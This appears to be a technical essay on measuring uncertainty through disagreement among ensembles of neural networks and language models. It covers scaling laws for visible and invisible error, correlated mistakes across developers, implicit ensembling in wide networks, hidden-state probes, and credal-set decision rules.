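Another measure of disagreement is how much pooling reduces log loss, which is the members' average log loss minus the log loss of their pooled prediction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer geometric pooling for this. It multiplies the members' probabilities for each answer, takes the cube root (for three members), and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here it gives A a probability of 0.944 and reduces the loss by 0.182 bits, whichever answer is right. Ordinary averaging reduces it by 0.04 bits if A is right and 1.57 bits if B is.

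The two measures are nearly equal in this example, but the two pooled predictions, 0.853 and 0.944, are quite different. The members' outputs don't determine which prediction, if either, is the ensemble's credence.

Small ensembles understate disagreement because each member pulls the pooled prediction toward itself. A common correction multiplies the measured disagreement by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of members. For three members, this raises 0.186 bits to 0.28 bits. The correction assumes that the members are independent and make similar predictions, and it can fail badly when their predictions differ widely. If two members give answer A probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, their disagreement is 0.92 bits. The corrected value is 1.84 bits, which exceeds the 1-bit maximum for two possible answers.

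Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, warn against overinterpreting these quantities. The mean member entropy, which researchers often treat as outcome randomness, also depends on information the members lack. If the question in the example has one correct answer, there is no outcome randomness, yet the mean entropy is 0.415 bits.

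Mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. Statisticians often represent complete ignorance about a chance by a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, which gives a mutual information of only 0.28 bits. The value is 1 bit for a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, even though the observer has narrowed the possibilities to two. Mutual information measures how much the members' predictions diverge, so a low value need not mean that the learner knows much.

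### Visible and invisible error

Measuring disagreement between models can fail to reveal information that all of them miss. For example, if ten predictors trained with different seeds each output the overall token frequencies in every context, they would agree almost perfectly while using none of the information in the context.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make this exact by splitting the members' reducible error, which is their average loss minus the irreducible loss that even a perfect predictor would incur:

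average member loss − irreducible loss = (average member loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − irreducible loss)

They call the first part on the right visible, because pooling removes it and disagreement among members reveals it. The second, invisible part remains after pooling and includes the errors that all members share because no network of that size and design could do better.

In their largest seed ensemble, three models of 9.7 billion parameters from the open Delphi family, disagreement between seeds accounts for only a small part of the reducible error. The members' average loss is 0.644 bits per byte and the pooled loss is 0.628, a reduction of 0.016 bits, or 0.023 after correcting for ensemble size. The irreducible loss is unknown, but it can't exceed 0.481 bits per byte, the lowest loss that any model has achieved on the same text. At that value, the reducible error is 0.162 bits,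 and disagreement accounts for 14% of it. At 0.375 bits, the bottom of the range that the researchers consider, the share is 9%.

### How disagreement changes with size

As models grow, both parts shrink roughly according to power laws, with each proportional to a negative power of N, the number of parameters. A part shrinks faster when its exponent is larger in magnitude.

| Family | Parameters per member | Visible error: exponent | Invisible error: exponent | Fall in visible error with tenfold growth | Fall in invisible error with tenfold growth |
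|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 405 million | 0.20 | 0.29 | 37% | 48% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 0.16 | 0.24 | 31% | 43% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pairs | 0.5 billion to 15 billion | 0.12 | 0.28 | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 0.4 billion to 9.7 billion | 0.20 | 0.33 | 37% | 53% |
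| Character-level models | 0.9 million to 170 million | 0.08 | 0.17 | 17% | 32% |

The visible exponents range from about 0.08 to 0.20, and the invisible error falls faster in every family. Larger models disagree less in absolute terms, but their disagreement accounts for a growing share of the remaining error. If the fitted laws still held at a trillion parameters, that share would be between 13% and 33%, depending on the family. This is a long extrapolation, and even at that size most of the reducible error would be invisible.

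In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that uncertainty estimates from ensembles and Bayesian methods also follow power laws, and argued that even large data sets usually leave a meaningful amount of model uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues respond that these laws describe only the uncertainty visible as disagreement between models. A steady fall in disagreement shows that the models are converging, possibly on a shared error.

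Disagreement also depends on the text. As model size increased in the Pythia family, disagreement fell fastest on tokens that were easy for a reference model to predict and more slowly on difficult ones, so agreement on easy tokens is weak evidence of agreement on difficult ones. Disagreement could be several times higher on specialized material, such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal mathematical proofs, than on web text. After an initial phase, more training data had little effect on disagreement between the character-level models. Context beyond the first 16 tokens or so had only a weak effect in most families.

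The exponents are uncertain. The one for Pythia drops from 0.20 to 0.14 when the fit includes two smaller sizes, and sensitivity checks show that it also depends on the researchers' decision to exclude Pythia runs with unusually high loss. The irreducible loss does not affect the law for disagreement, but it does affect the estimate of invisible error. The visible share rises with size only if the irreducible loss is above roughly 0.3 bits per byte. If the irreducible loss were zero, the share would fall with size in all the public families. The range that the researchers retain, 0.38 to 0.48, is above this threshold, but it comes from a fit with its own assumptions.

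Comparison with a larger model can reveal some of the error that smaller models share. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss than a single larger model with the same total number of parameters or the same training compute. The fitted laws predict that ensembles will have the lower loss once the models are large enough, but for Pythia pairs trained on a fixed data set, the predicted crossover lies between about 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member.

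### Disagreement and entropy as predictors of error

Averages over text do not show whether disagreement identifies the contexts where a model can still improve. Testing this requires the reducible error in each context, which depends on the true probabilities. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model's predictions to approximate those probabilities and measured how far each ensemble member's prediction diverged from them. They then fitted one straight line to predict this divergence from the ensemble's disagreement and another to predict it from a single member's entropy.

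The table gives R² for the largest models tested in each public family. R² is the share of the variation that each line explained on 1,280 held-out contexts.

| Family | Stand-in for the truth | Disagreement | Entropy of one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | MPT-30B | 0.351 | 0.265 |
| DataDecide | OLMo-7B | 0.273 | 0.127 |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.536 | 0.096 |
| Delphi | Delphi 25B | 0.347 | 0.116 |

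Disagreement between models did better than entropy in all four families. This is to be expected, because even a perfect predictor has high entropy when a text has many acceptable continuations, while perfect predictors would agree with each other. Factual questions with one right answer don't cause this problem for entropy, so the advantage of disagreement may be smaller there.

In the character-level models, entropy was a better predictor than disagreement at every size. These models were tiny, with at most 51 million parameters. Much of their error may come from shared ignorance, which raises every member's entropy without making the members disagree. Anyone who uses disagreement to find gaps in a model's knowledge should therefore check that it predicts better than entropy for that kind of model.

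The estimated visible share also depends on the choice of reference model. For Qwen and Delphi, the reference is a larger model from the same family, which probably shares some of the members' mistakes. The test counts those shared mistakes as correct, so it leaves out part of the error that disagreement is worst at detecting. At best, disagreement explained only about half of the variation.

### The cost of cheap ensembles

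Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so researchers have developed many cheaper substitutes. Some keep several checkpoints from a single training run, and others share most of the network and vary only the last layer. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) survey these methods in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* and find that ensembles whose full networks reach separate solutions give the best uncertainty estimates.

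Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured what one kind of sharing costs. They trained character-level models up to a certain point, then let a copy continue with the remaining data in a different order. They compared the disagreement between the original and the copy with that between two models trained separately from the start. The loss of disagreement followed an approximate law:

share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

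Two models that share the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than two trained independently. Sharing even a tenth reduces disagreement by 31%, and sharing nine tenths reduces it by 82%. Sharing half of the training saves only a quarter of the total work, because the second half still has to be run twice.

The measured branches shared between 0.5% and 62.5% of their training, so the figure for nine tenths is an extrapolation. It is probably too low, because the formula gives 86% for models that share all of their training, which are identical and lose 100%. There was also only one original model at each size, and none was larger than about 170 million parameters.

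Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs even fewer computing resources. It freezes the trained network and trains only small matrices added to it, so several sets of these matrices can share one large model. Pairs of LoRA models disagreed two to four times less than pairs that branched at the same point and continued to train all their weights. On one test set, their disagreement was only 9% to 18% of that between independent models. The LoRA runs also used different optimizer settings, so the number of trainable weights may not be the only cause.

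If these average losses applied to the three-member example, its 0.186 bits would shrink to about 0.07 for models that shared half their training and to 0.02–0.03 for LoRA models. An observer could easily mistake values this small for consensus. Assistants built on the same base model share nearly all of their pretraining, so their agreement should probably be discounted to a similar degree, although the experiment did not cover post-training.

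Rewarding members for disagreeing doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers added such a reward for models that branched late, disagreement rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the members' individual predictions got worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit from pooling. Training can therefore raise disagreement artificially, just as it can artificially lower entropy.

### Shared mistakes across developers

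The mistakes of models from different companies are far from independent, even though the models differ in architecture, training recipe and at least some data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. Some of the excess may arise because certain wrong options are more plausible, which would mislead even unrelated models. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

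Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing a model from another family helps so little. They define false agreement as the share of false claims that both models accept. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

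Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict from its internal activations and found average correlations of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, two models with those correlations would both accept 9.8% of false claims within a family and 8.2% across families. The measured rates were 9.8% and 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations, the rate was slightly higher across families than within them. Lowering each model's error rate helps more than using models from different families, because it reduces both the false agreement expected by chance and the amount added by correlation.

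Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must both be wrong about the same claim. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and this check misses the error.

Adding models provides less new information than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models acting as judges. By the standard formula for correlated votes, the panel is worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. With independent errors, they would all have been wrong on less than one item.

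Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% rate is uncertain because it rests on so few cases, and some of the 17 may reflect faulty answer keys. The models may also have given different wrong answers, in which case comparing the answers would have shown that at least some were wrong.

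Repeated samples from one model are an even weaker substitute for an ensemble, because they share the same weights. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers from GPT-4.1 (released in 2025) agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. In an exploratory comparison, smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

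### What agreement and disagreement license

Suppose someone relies on a model that gives answer A a probability of 0.99, then learns that two other versions of the model, trained from different random seeds, gave 0.97 and 0.60. Evidently the data and training procedure did not determine that probability. The user should stop treating it as a measure of how strongly the evidence favors A, and should look for further evidence if much depends on the answer. This inference is weaker if the model that gave 0.60 is known to be worse or was trained on different text.

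The disagreement doesn't show that the first model's credence is imprecise. Two Bayesians with different priors can study the same data and end up with precise credences of 0.99 and 0.60. Whether the three models together form a credal set is a separate question, which arises only if the whole ensemble is treated as the believer. If a system averages its members' predictions and always acts on the result, its prediction of 0.853 is as precise as any single network's.

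Agreement between models makes it less likely that their confidence is an accident of whatever the experimenter varied, especially when there are many models. If 26% of all possible training runs would favor another answer, a sample of ten runs would still miss all of them about 5% of the time, and a sample of three about 41% of the time. Three agreeing seeds therefore rule out very little. Comparing models across recipes and developers tests more possible causes than comparing seeds, but the models may still share errors. Wider networks may also agree more for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

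Even if independently trained models agreed perfectly on the right answer, this would not show that they have precise credences. Ten forecasters who each announced the midpoint of the interval from Walley's model would agree, although none of them would have a precise credence.

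## Looking for several predictors inside one network

Often only one model exists, so there are no others to compare it with. Some of the disagreement that a comparison would show might still be recoverable from inside that model. A large network has thousands of units in each layer, and its output combines contributions from all of them. If groups of units work as separate predictors, one confident answer could be the average of many different ones. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this "implicit ensembling" and offers it as an explanation for why larger networks tend to disagree less with each other.

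### Averages of averages agree

The argument starts from a case that involves no hypothesis about the inside of a network. Suppose someone trains a large number of networks that differ only in their random seed, and sorts them into groups of M. Each group averages its members' probabilities:

p(y | x, group i) = (1/M) Σⱼ p(y | x, θᵢⱼ)

Here θᵢⱼ stands for the weights of network j in group i. All the networks come from the same training procedure, so by the law of large numbers, each group's average approaches the average over all networks the procedure could produce as M grows. Two large groups therefore make nearly the same prediction, however much the networks within them differ.

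The chain rule for mutual information shows where the disagreement goes:

I(answer; network) = I(answer; group) + I(answer; network | group)

The left side, the disagreement among all the networks, equals the disagreement between groups plus the average disagreement within them. As M grows, the total and the within-group term approach the same value, so the between-group term goes to zero.

Suppose 90% of the networks that training could produce are certain of answer A, and the other 10% are certain of B. The total disagreement is 0.469 bits. With many groups, it divides as follows.

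| Networks per group | Disagreement between groups | Disagreement within groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 bits | 0 bits |
| 10 | 0.084 bits | 0.385 bits |
| 100 | 0.007 bits | 0.462 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.001 bits | 0.468 bits |

Someone who saw only the averages of groups of 100 networks would see close agreement at about 0.9, even though one network in ten contradicts the favored answer.

Kirsch demonstrated the effect on a small regression problem with four training points. He compared ten groups of networks as he increased the size of each group from 1 to 64. The disagreement between groups shrank even far from the training points, where the data provide little information. Random forests, which average many decision trees, behaved the same way, so the effect comes from averaging and isn't specific to neural networks.

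His larger test used 24 Wide-ResNet-28-1 networks, a type of image classifier, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set. He regrouped them into 12 pairs, 8 triples and so on, down to two groups of 12, and measured their disagreement on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs unlike the training images. As the groups grew, disagreement concentrated at lower values. Disagreement also became slightly worse at distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, and he argues that this was enough to erase its advantage over simpler scores such as entropy.

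In this design, larger groups also mean fewer groups, and small ensembles understate disagreement. When differences are small, going from 24 single networks to two groups of 12 should reduce the measured disagreement by a factor of about 23. Averaging within groups accounts for a factor of 12, and having fewer groups accounts for a further factor of almost 2. The regression experiment avoids this problem because it kept ten groups throughout.

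### From many networks to one

The derivation covers averaging the probabilities of separately trained networks. Kirsch only hypothesizes that it extends to a single network. Multiplying by a weight matrix sums contributions from many units, and average pooling averages features from different parts of an image. He compares both operations to averaging an ensemble's predictions. If the comparison holds, an ensemble of wide networks is an ensemble of ensembles, and the networks should disagree less as they get wider.

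The hypothesis can reconcile sharp outputs with strong disagreement among the predictors only if the network averages their raw scores before converting them into probabilities. If it averaged probabilities instead, a sharp output would rule out strong disagreement, because the disagreement can't exceed the entropy of the average. An average probability of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the predictors can disagree by at most 0.08 bits. If a tenth of them were certain of another answer, the average could not be above 0.90.

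Networks add up raw scores, but this alone is weak evidence that they contain several predictors. Suppose the last layer has four units, which contribute 4, 3, −1 and −1.4 to the log-odds of answer A over B. The total is 4.6, or a probability of 0.99 for A. We can also split the units into two pairs and treat each pair as a sub-predictor whose output is twice the pair's sum. The average of the two outputs is then the same 4.6.

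| How the units are paired | Sub-predictors' log-odds | Sub-predictors' probabilities of A |
|---|---|---|
| 4 with −1.4, and 3 with −1 | 5.2 and 4.0 | 0.995 and 0.982 |
| 4 with 3, and −1 with −1.4 | 14.0 and −4.8 | 0.999999 and 0.008 |

The same network seems to contain two predictors that agree or two that directly contradict each other, depending on how its parts are paired. Any network with such a layer can be split this way, whether or not it has been trained. Evidence for implicit ensembling therefore has to show that one division is more than an arbitrary way of grouping the parts.

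Experiments on width provide some indirect evidence. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) expected disagreement to rise with size, because a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten simple networks with two hidden layers, varying the width and the amount of training data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was low for wide networks with little training data, where they had expected it to peak. There, the ensembles disagreed less about images of house numbers, which they had not trained on, than about the kind of image they had trained on, so using disagreement to flag unfamiliar images worked worse than guessing. Fellaji and Pennerath left the cause open. Internal averaging might explain a general fall in disagreement, but it doesn't obviously explain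 this reversal, since it should reduce disagreement on both kinds of image.

Kirsch repeated the MNIST experiment with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, widened up to 128 times. He again trained ten networks at each width and also tested them on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The AUROC in the table measures how well disagreement separates clothing from digits.

| Width | Mean disagreement on digits | Mean disagreement on clothing | AUROC |
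|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Accuracy on digits stayed between 98.0% and 98.7%. Disagreement shrank but became slightly better for detecting unfamiliar images, so the shrinkage did no harm where disagreement is used only to rank inputs.

Disagreement fell too little to fit the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a network averages independent predictors whose number grows in proportion to its width. In that case, a 128-fold increase in width should reduce disagreement by a factor of roughly 128. The measured reduction was a factor of about 4 on digits and 2 on clothing, and on clothing disagreement stopped falling at 32 times the base width. In the language model families compared earlier, tenfold growth in size removed only 17% to 37% of the disagreement, which also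 falls short of the predicted rate. The internal predictors could be making correlated errors, which averaging can't remove, but a hypothesis that allows any amount of correlation fits almost any rate of decline.

### Cutting a wide network into parts

A more direct approach is to look for the sub-predictors. Kirsch took one MNIST network at 64 times the base width, froze its weights, and trained ten masks. Each mask selects rows and columns of every weight matrix, leaving a smaller network within the original. The training objective rewarded the masks for low error on the training digits and for differing from one another.

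The ten sub-models disagreed with each other almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the original width. Their disagreement could be used to detect clothing images almost as well as the disagreement within an ensemble of narrower networks. Kirsch takes this as support for the idea that the wide network contains diverse components, but acknowledges that it doesn't prove that implicit ensembling causes the fall in disagreement.

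The search may have created the diversity it found. At this width the hidden layers have 4,096 and 2,048 units, so there are an enormous number of possible masks, and the objective favored dissimilar ones. The objective did not directly reward different predictions, but it required the sub-models to do well only on the training digits. On other images they may disagree simply because each is missing a different part of the network. Similarly, when Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded language models for disagreeing, the additional disagreement came mostly from worse individual predictions.

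One of Kirsch's own results adds to this doubt. The entropy of the sub-models' averaged prediction was worse at detecting clothing images than the entropy of the intact network's prediction. If the network had been averaging these ten predictors, their average should have behaved much like the network. Kirsch suggests the masks may not have covered all the weights. This could explain the mismatch, but it would also mean that the ten sub-models are not the ensemble the network averages.

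Two controls would make the experiment more informative. One is to recombine the sub-models and check whether they reproduce the intact network's probabilities on each new image. The other is to run the same search on a network with random weights. If that search also produced sub-models that fit the digits and disagreed elsewhere, the original result would reflect the search more than the trained network.

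Kirsch's experiment with pretrained vision models uses no trained masks. These models average features from a grid of image regions before classifying the image. Kirsch removed the averaging and applied the final layer to each region separately, which gave between 4 and 49 sub-models for three ResNet-type models and up to 256 for MaxViT, a vision transformer. He then tested how well disagreement among the regions predicted mistakes on ImageNet-v2, a harder test set for models trained on ImageNet photographs.

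The results were mixed. One of his scores measures how strongly accuracy falls as uncertainty rises. Compared with using the original model's entropy, the finest grid improved this score from 0.046 to 0.054 for ResNet-152 and from 0.044 to 0.050 for Wide ResNet-101-2, but worsened it from 0.046 to 0.043 for ResNeXt-101 and from 0.043 to 0.037 for MaxViT. Weighting MaxViT's regions by their raw scores brought its result back to 0.043. The finest grid also worsened calibration for the ResNet-type models unless he adjusted the temperature.

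These sub-models at least correspond to a real averaging step in the network, but they share the same weights and differ only in which part of the image they cover. If one region contains a dog and another contains grass, the sub-models should classify them differently even when the photograph is unambiguous. Disagreement between regions is therefore poor evidence of disagreement between hypotheses about the whole image.

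Even sub-models that engineers build into one network may not be separate predictors. *Embedded Ensembles* (2022) examines designs in which several models share most of their weights, and identifies two training regimes, one where the models are nearly independent and another where they are small variations on a single model. We can't tell which regime a network is in by counting its parts.

### What happens at infinite width

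Kirsch also appeals to the theory of infinitely wide networks, though he calls the connection speculative. He argues that as width goes to infinity, every random initialization of an architecture leads to the same trained predictor, so disagreement vanishes, but the theory he cites implies something different.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give a formula for the trained network. If f₀ is the network's output before training, then after full training with squared error its output is

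f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

X and Y are the training inputs and their targets. Θ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. At infinite width, Θ is the same for every initialization. But f₀ is still random, and training removes its influence only at the training inputs.

Networks that start with different outputs can still disagree on new inputs after training. Suppose there is one training input with a target of 1, and any change in a network's output there produces half as much change at some new input. One network starts with outputs of 0.4 at the training input and −0.2 at the new one. Training raises the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.3, so the network predicts 0.1 at the new input. A second network starts at −0.4 and 0.6. Training raises these by 1.4 and 0.7, so it predicts 1.3. Both networks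 fit the training data perfectly, but their predictions at the new input differ by 1.2.

Lee and colleagues compared the theory with 100 trained networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units. The mean and spread of their outputs closely matched the predicted values, and the spread did not vanish.

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) shows that the remaining spread generally doesn't match any Bayesian posterior, because the networks' initial outputs lack some of the variance that the kernel implies. Adding a suitable random function to each network before training supplies the missing variance, so the ensemble samples from a Bayesian posterior and makes more cautious predictions. An ordinary ensemble of very wide networks is overconfident by this standard, although its members still disagree.

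Agreement at infinite width is more plausible under a different scaling of the output. The kernel theory divides the sum of N units' contributions by √N, while the scheme in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) divides it by N. If 10,000 units each contribute +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 100 in size, so the initial output is about 1 when divided by √N and 0.01 when divided by N. As width increases, dividing by N shrinks the random initial output toward zero, and differences between trained networks can disappear with it. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) analyzes the variation that remains at finite width under this kind of scaling, and finds that networks with stronger feature learning are closer to their infinite-width limit. Kirsch's conclusion may therefore hold for some networks, but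 the agreement would come from random contributions canceling out, which doesn't require the network to contain competing predictors.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) come closest to proving that widening a network is like averaging several networks. They study a simplified network whose hidden units are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the last layer, starting from zero. If each model has more units than training examples, and nothing penalizes large weights, the average of infinitely many such models makes exactly the same predictions as a single infinitely wide one.

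This supports part of the hypothesis, because extra width can have the same effect on predictions as averaging. It does not show that the wide model contains the narrow ones as working parts. Dern and colleagues also find that the variance among the narrow models measures how much a prediction is expected to change if the model is made wider. This variance is proportional to a Bayesian measure of uncertainty only under special assumptions about the hidden units. The disagreement that disappears in wider models may therefore have reflected the narrow models' limited capacity rather than a lack of evidence. If so, recovering it would reveal little about what the data leave uncertain.

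### Reading uncertainty from hidden states

A model could also represent its own uncertainty without containing several predictors. Researchers look for such a representation with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activations. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify tokens where a small model was unsure but a larger one was confident. They treated those cases as gaps in the small model's knowledge, and cases where both models were unsure as approximately random.

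One test used tokens for which the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits. A linear probe on its activations predicted whether the 30-billion-parameter version would be nearly certain or about as unsure as the smaller model, with an AUROC of 0.94 on Wikipedia text. Using the smaller model's entropy as the predictor gave an AUROC of 0.54. Without further training, the same probe reached 0.82 on computer code and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums. The test was easier than practical use because it left out tokens on which the larger model had an intermediate entropy. Including them reduced accuracy from the high 80s to about 75% in one comparison.

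These results from 2024 did not carry over well to a harder test on other models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how well entropy, disagreement between models and an adapted version of the probe predict a model's divergence from a stronger reference model. For the largest models tested, the probe's R² was 0.10 for Pythia, −0.08 for DataDecide, −1.35 for Qwen and −1.59 for Delphi. A negative value means predicting the average divergence for every context would have worked better. Entropy and disagreement both had positive R² in all four families.

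The hidden states may still contain the information despite the low scores. A linear probe on a large model has thousands of weights, but the probes had only 1,152 contexts for fitting and 384 for validation. Entropy and disagreement each required fitting only a slope and an intercept. The task was also harder than choosing between two well-separated classes, because the probe had to predict an amount. A probe that ranked contexts correctly could still get a negative R² if its predictions were on the wrong scale. For now, though, a probe of this kind can't replace comparing several models.

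A probe can succeed by extracting information that the model never uses. Ahdritz and colleagues partly addressed this with a behavioral test. They gave the model a prompt completed with one candidate token, then a marker for the start of a new document, then the same prompt again. They expected the model to copy the candidate if it lacked knowledge, and to be less influenced by it if it knew that many continuations were acceptable.

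This test had an AUROC of 0.71 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with the 30-billion version as the reference, compared with 0.56 for entropy. It depended heavily on the marker. In a separate comparison, removing the marker lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56. The test failed with Pythia models, where the AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.54, so the link between internal uncertainty and behavior appeared in one family of models but not in the other.

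### Connecting internal disagreement to belief

Suppose researchers found sub-predictors in a language model without training them to differ, identified the same ones by several methods, and could recombine them to reproduce the model's answers to new questions. This would be good evidence that the sub-predictors exist, but not that they are part of the model's belief state, because later layers might use only their average.

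Researchers could test whether disagreement between sub-predictors matters by removing it. Suppose two sub-predictors give an answer probabilities of 0.99 and 0.81, and the whole model gives it 0.90. Researchers could edit the activations so that both sub-predictors give 0.90, while keeping the model's output the same. They could then check whether the model became less willing to adopt a different answer from the context, look for more information, or turn down a bet. If nothing changed across many questions and kinds of behavior, the disagreement would not affect how the model predicts, updates or chooses, and there would be no reason to include it in the model's belief state.

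If the model's behavior did change, the model would be using information about its own uncertainty, but it could still have precise credences, like the Bayesian who doesn't know how a coin is biased. Evidence for a credal set would have to include behavior that no fixed weighting of the sub-predictors could explain.

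## Deciding whether an ensemble is a credal set

The same group of predictors can represent a precise credence or an imprecise one, depending on whether the predictors have weights. In the earlier example, three models give answer A probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.60. Equal weights produce an average of 0.853, while weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 produce 0.943. Fixing the weights gives the ensemble a single probability function, so its credence is precise. If no weights are chosen, all the possible weighted averages remain. They form the convex hull of the three predictions, which is a credal set that runs from 0.60 to 0.99 for answer A.

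### What could justify the weights

The standard Bayesian answer is to weight each model by its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood it gives the training data. Nobody can calculate this for every possible setting of a large network's parameters, so researchers usually train several networks from different random seeds and weight them equally. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) represents such an ensemble as an approximate posterior that puts a weight of 1/K on each of K networks.

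Equal weights are appropriate if the share of training runs that reach each kind of network is close to that kind's posterior probability. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) lists several ways this can fail. Different seeds may reach the same mode, or peak, of the posterior. The modes may have very different posterior probabilities, and training may discard good alternatives near a mode for a slightly better fit. Suppose networks near one mode have 70% of the posterior probability and give A a probability of 0.99, while those near another have 30% and give A 0.60. The Bayesian prediction is 0.87. If 95% of seeds reach the first mode and the rest reach the second, a large, equally weighted ensemble predicts 0.97.

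*Deep Ensembles* (2019) hypothesizes that these ensembles work well in practice because different seeds tend to reach modes that make different predictions. But *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) points out that exploring many modes doesn't guarantee sampling them in the right proportions. Ordinary training lacks the noise that some methods add to sample from the true posterior.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) defends the Bayesian reading by linking ensembles to a method that fits the prior to the data. Even if this is right, it doesn't favor equal weights. When several networks fit the training data equally well, a prior divided among them in any proportions fits just as well. If the three models in the example fit the training data equally well, the argument would support 0.943 as much as 0.853.

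In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) object that disagreement between models trained with different seeds mainly reflects randomness in the optimization. They instead train each ensemble member under a different assumption about how far future data might depart from the training data. They report that their method detects unfamiliar inputs better than other credal methods do.

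Their objection also applies to the unweighted reading. If the seeds don't sample the hypotheses that the evidence allows, equal weights are unjustified, and the convex hull of the seeds' predictions isn't the set of allowed predictions. Even without choosing weights, someone still has to decide which models to include.

### From bounds to a decision

For a convex hull, the lower and upper probabilities of an answer a come directly from the members' predictions pₘ(a):

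lower(a) = minₘ pₘ(a)

upper(a) = maxₘ pₘ(a)

These bounds are exact, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the numbers it averages.

The interval-dominance rule is one way to turn the bounds into a decision. Answer b dominates answer a when lower(b) > upper(a), in which case every function in the set ranks b above a. A system that follows the rule discards all dominated answers. If only one answer remains, the system commits to it. Otherwise it returns the remaining answers as a set.

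In the three-model example, the probability of A ranges from 0.60 to 0.99, so the probability of B, the only other answer, ranges from 0.01 to 0.40. The system commits to A because A's lower probability is greater than B's upper probability. If a fourth model gives A a probability of 0.45, A's lower probability falls to 0.45 and B's upper probability rises to 0.55, so the system can't commit to either answer. The equally weighted average probability of A falls only to 0.753, which still favors A.

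With two possible answers, the rule lets the system commit only if every member assigns the same answer a probability above 0.5. If 99 models assign A a probability of 0.99 and one assigns it 0.45, the average is 0.985, but the system doesn't commit.

Other rules can be less cautious when there are more than two answers. Maximality discards an answer if another answer beats it under every function in the set. E-admissibility keeps only answers that are best under at least one function. All three rules agree when there are two answers but can differ when there are three.

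| Two predictors' probabilities for A, B and C | Interval dominance keeps | Maximality keeps | E-admissibility keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.36, 0.30, 0.34 | A and B | A | A |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | A, B and C | A, B and C | A and C |

In the first row, both predictors favor A, but interval dominance keeps B because B's upper probability, 0.40, exceeds A's lower probability, 0.36. A system using this rule may therefore return two answers even if none of its predictors favors the second. In the second row, B is never the best answer because A or C always has a probability of at least 0.35, but neither A nor C is more probable than B under both predictors.

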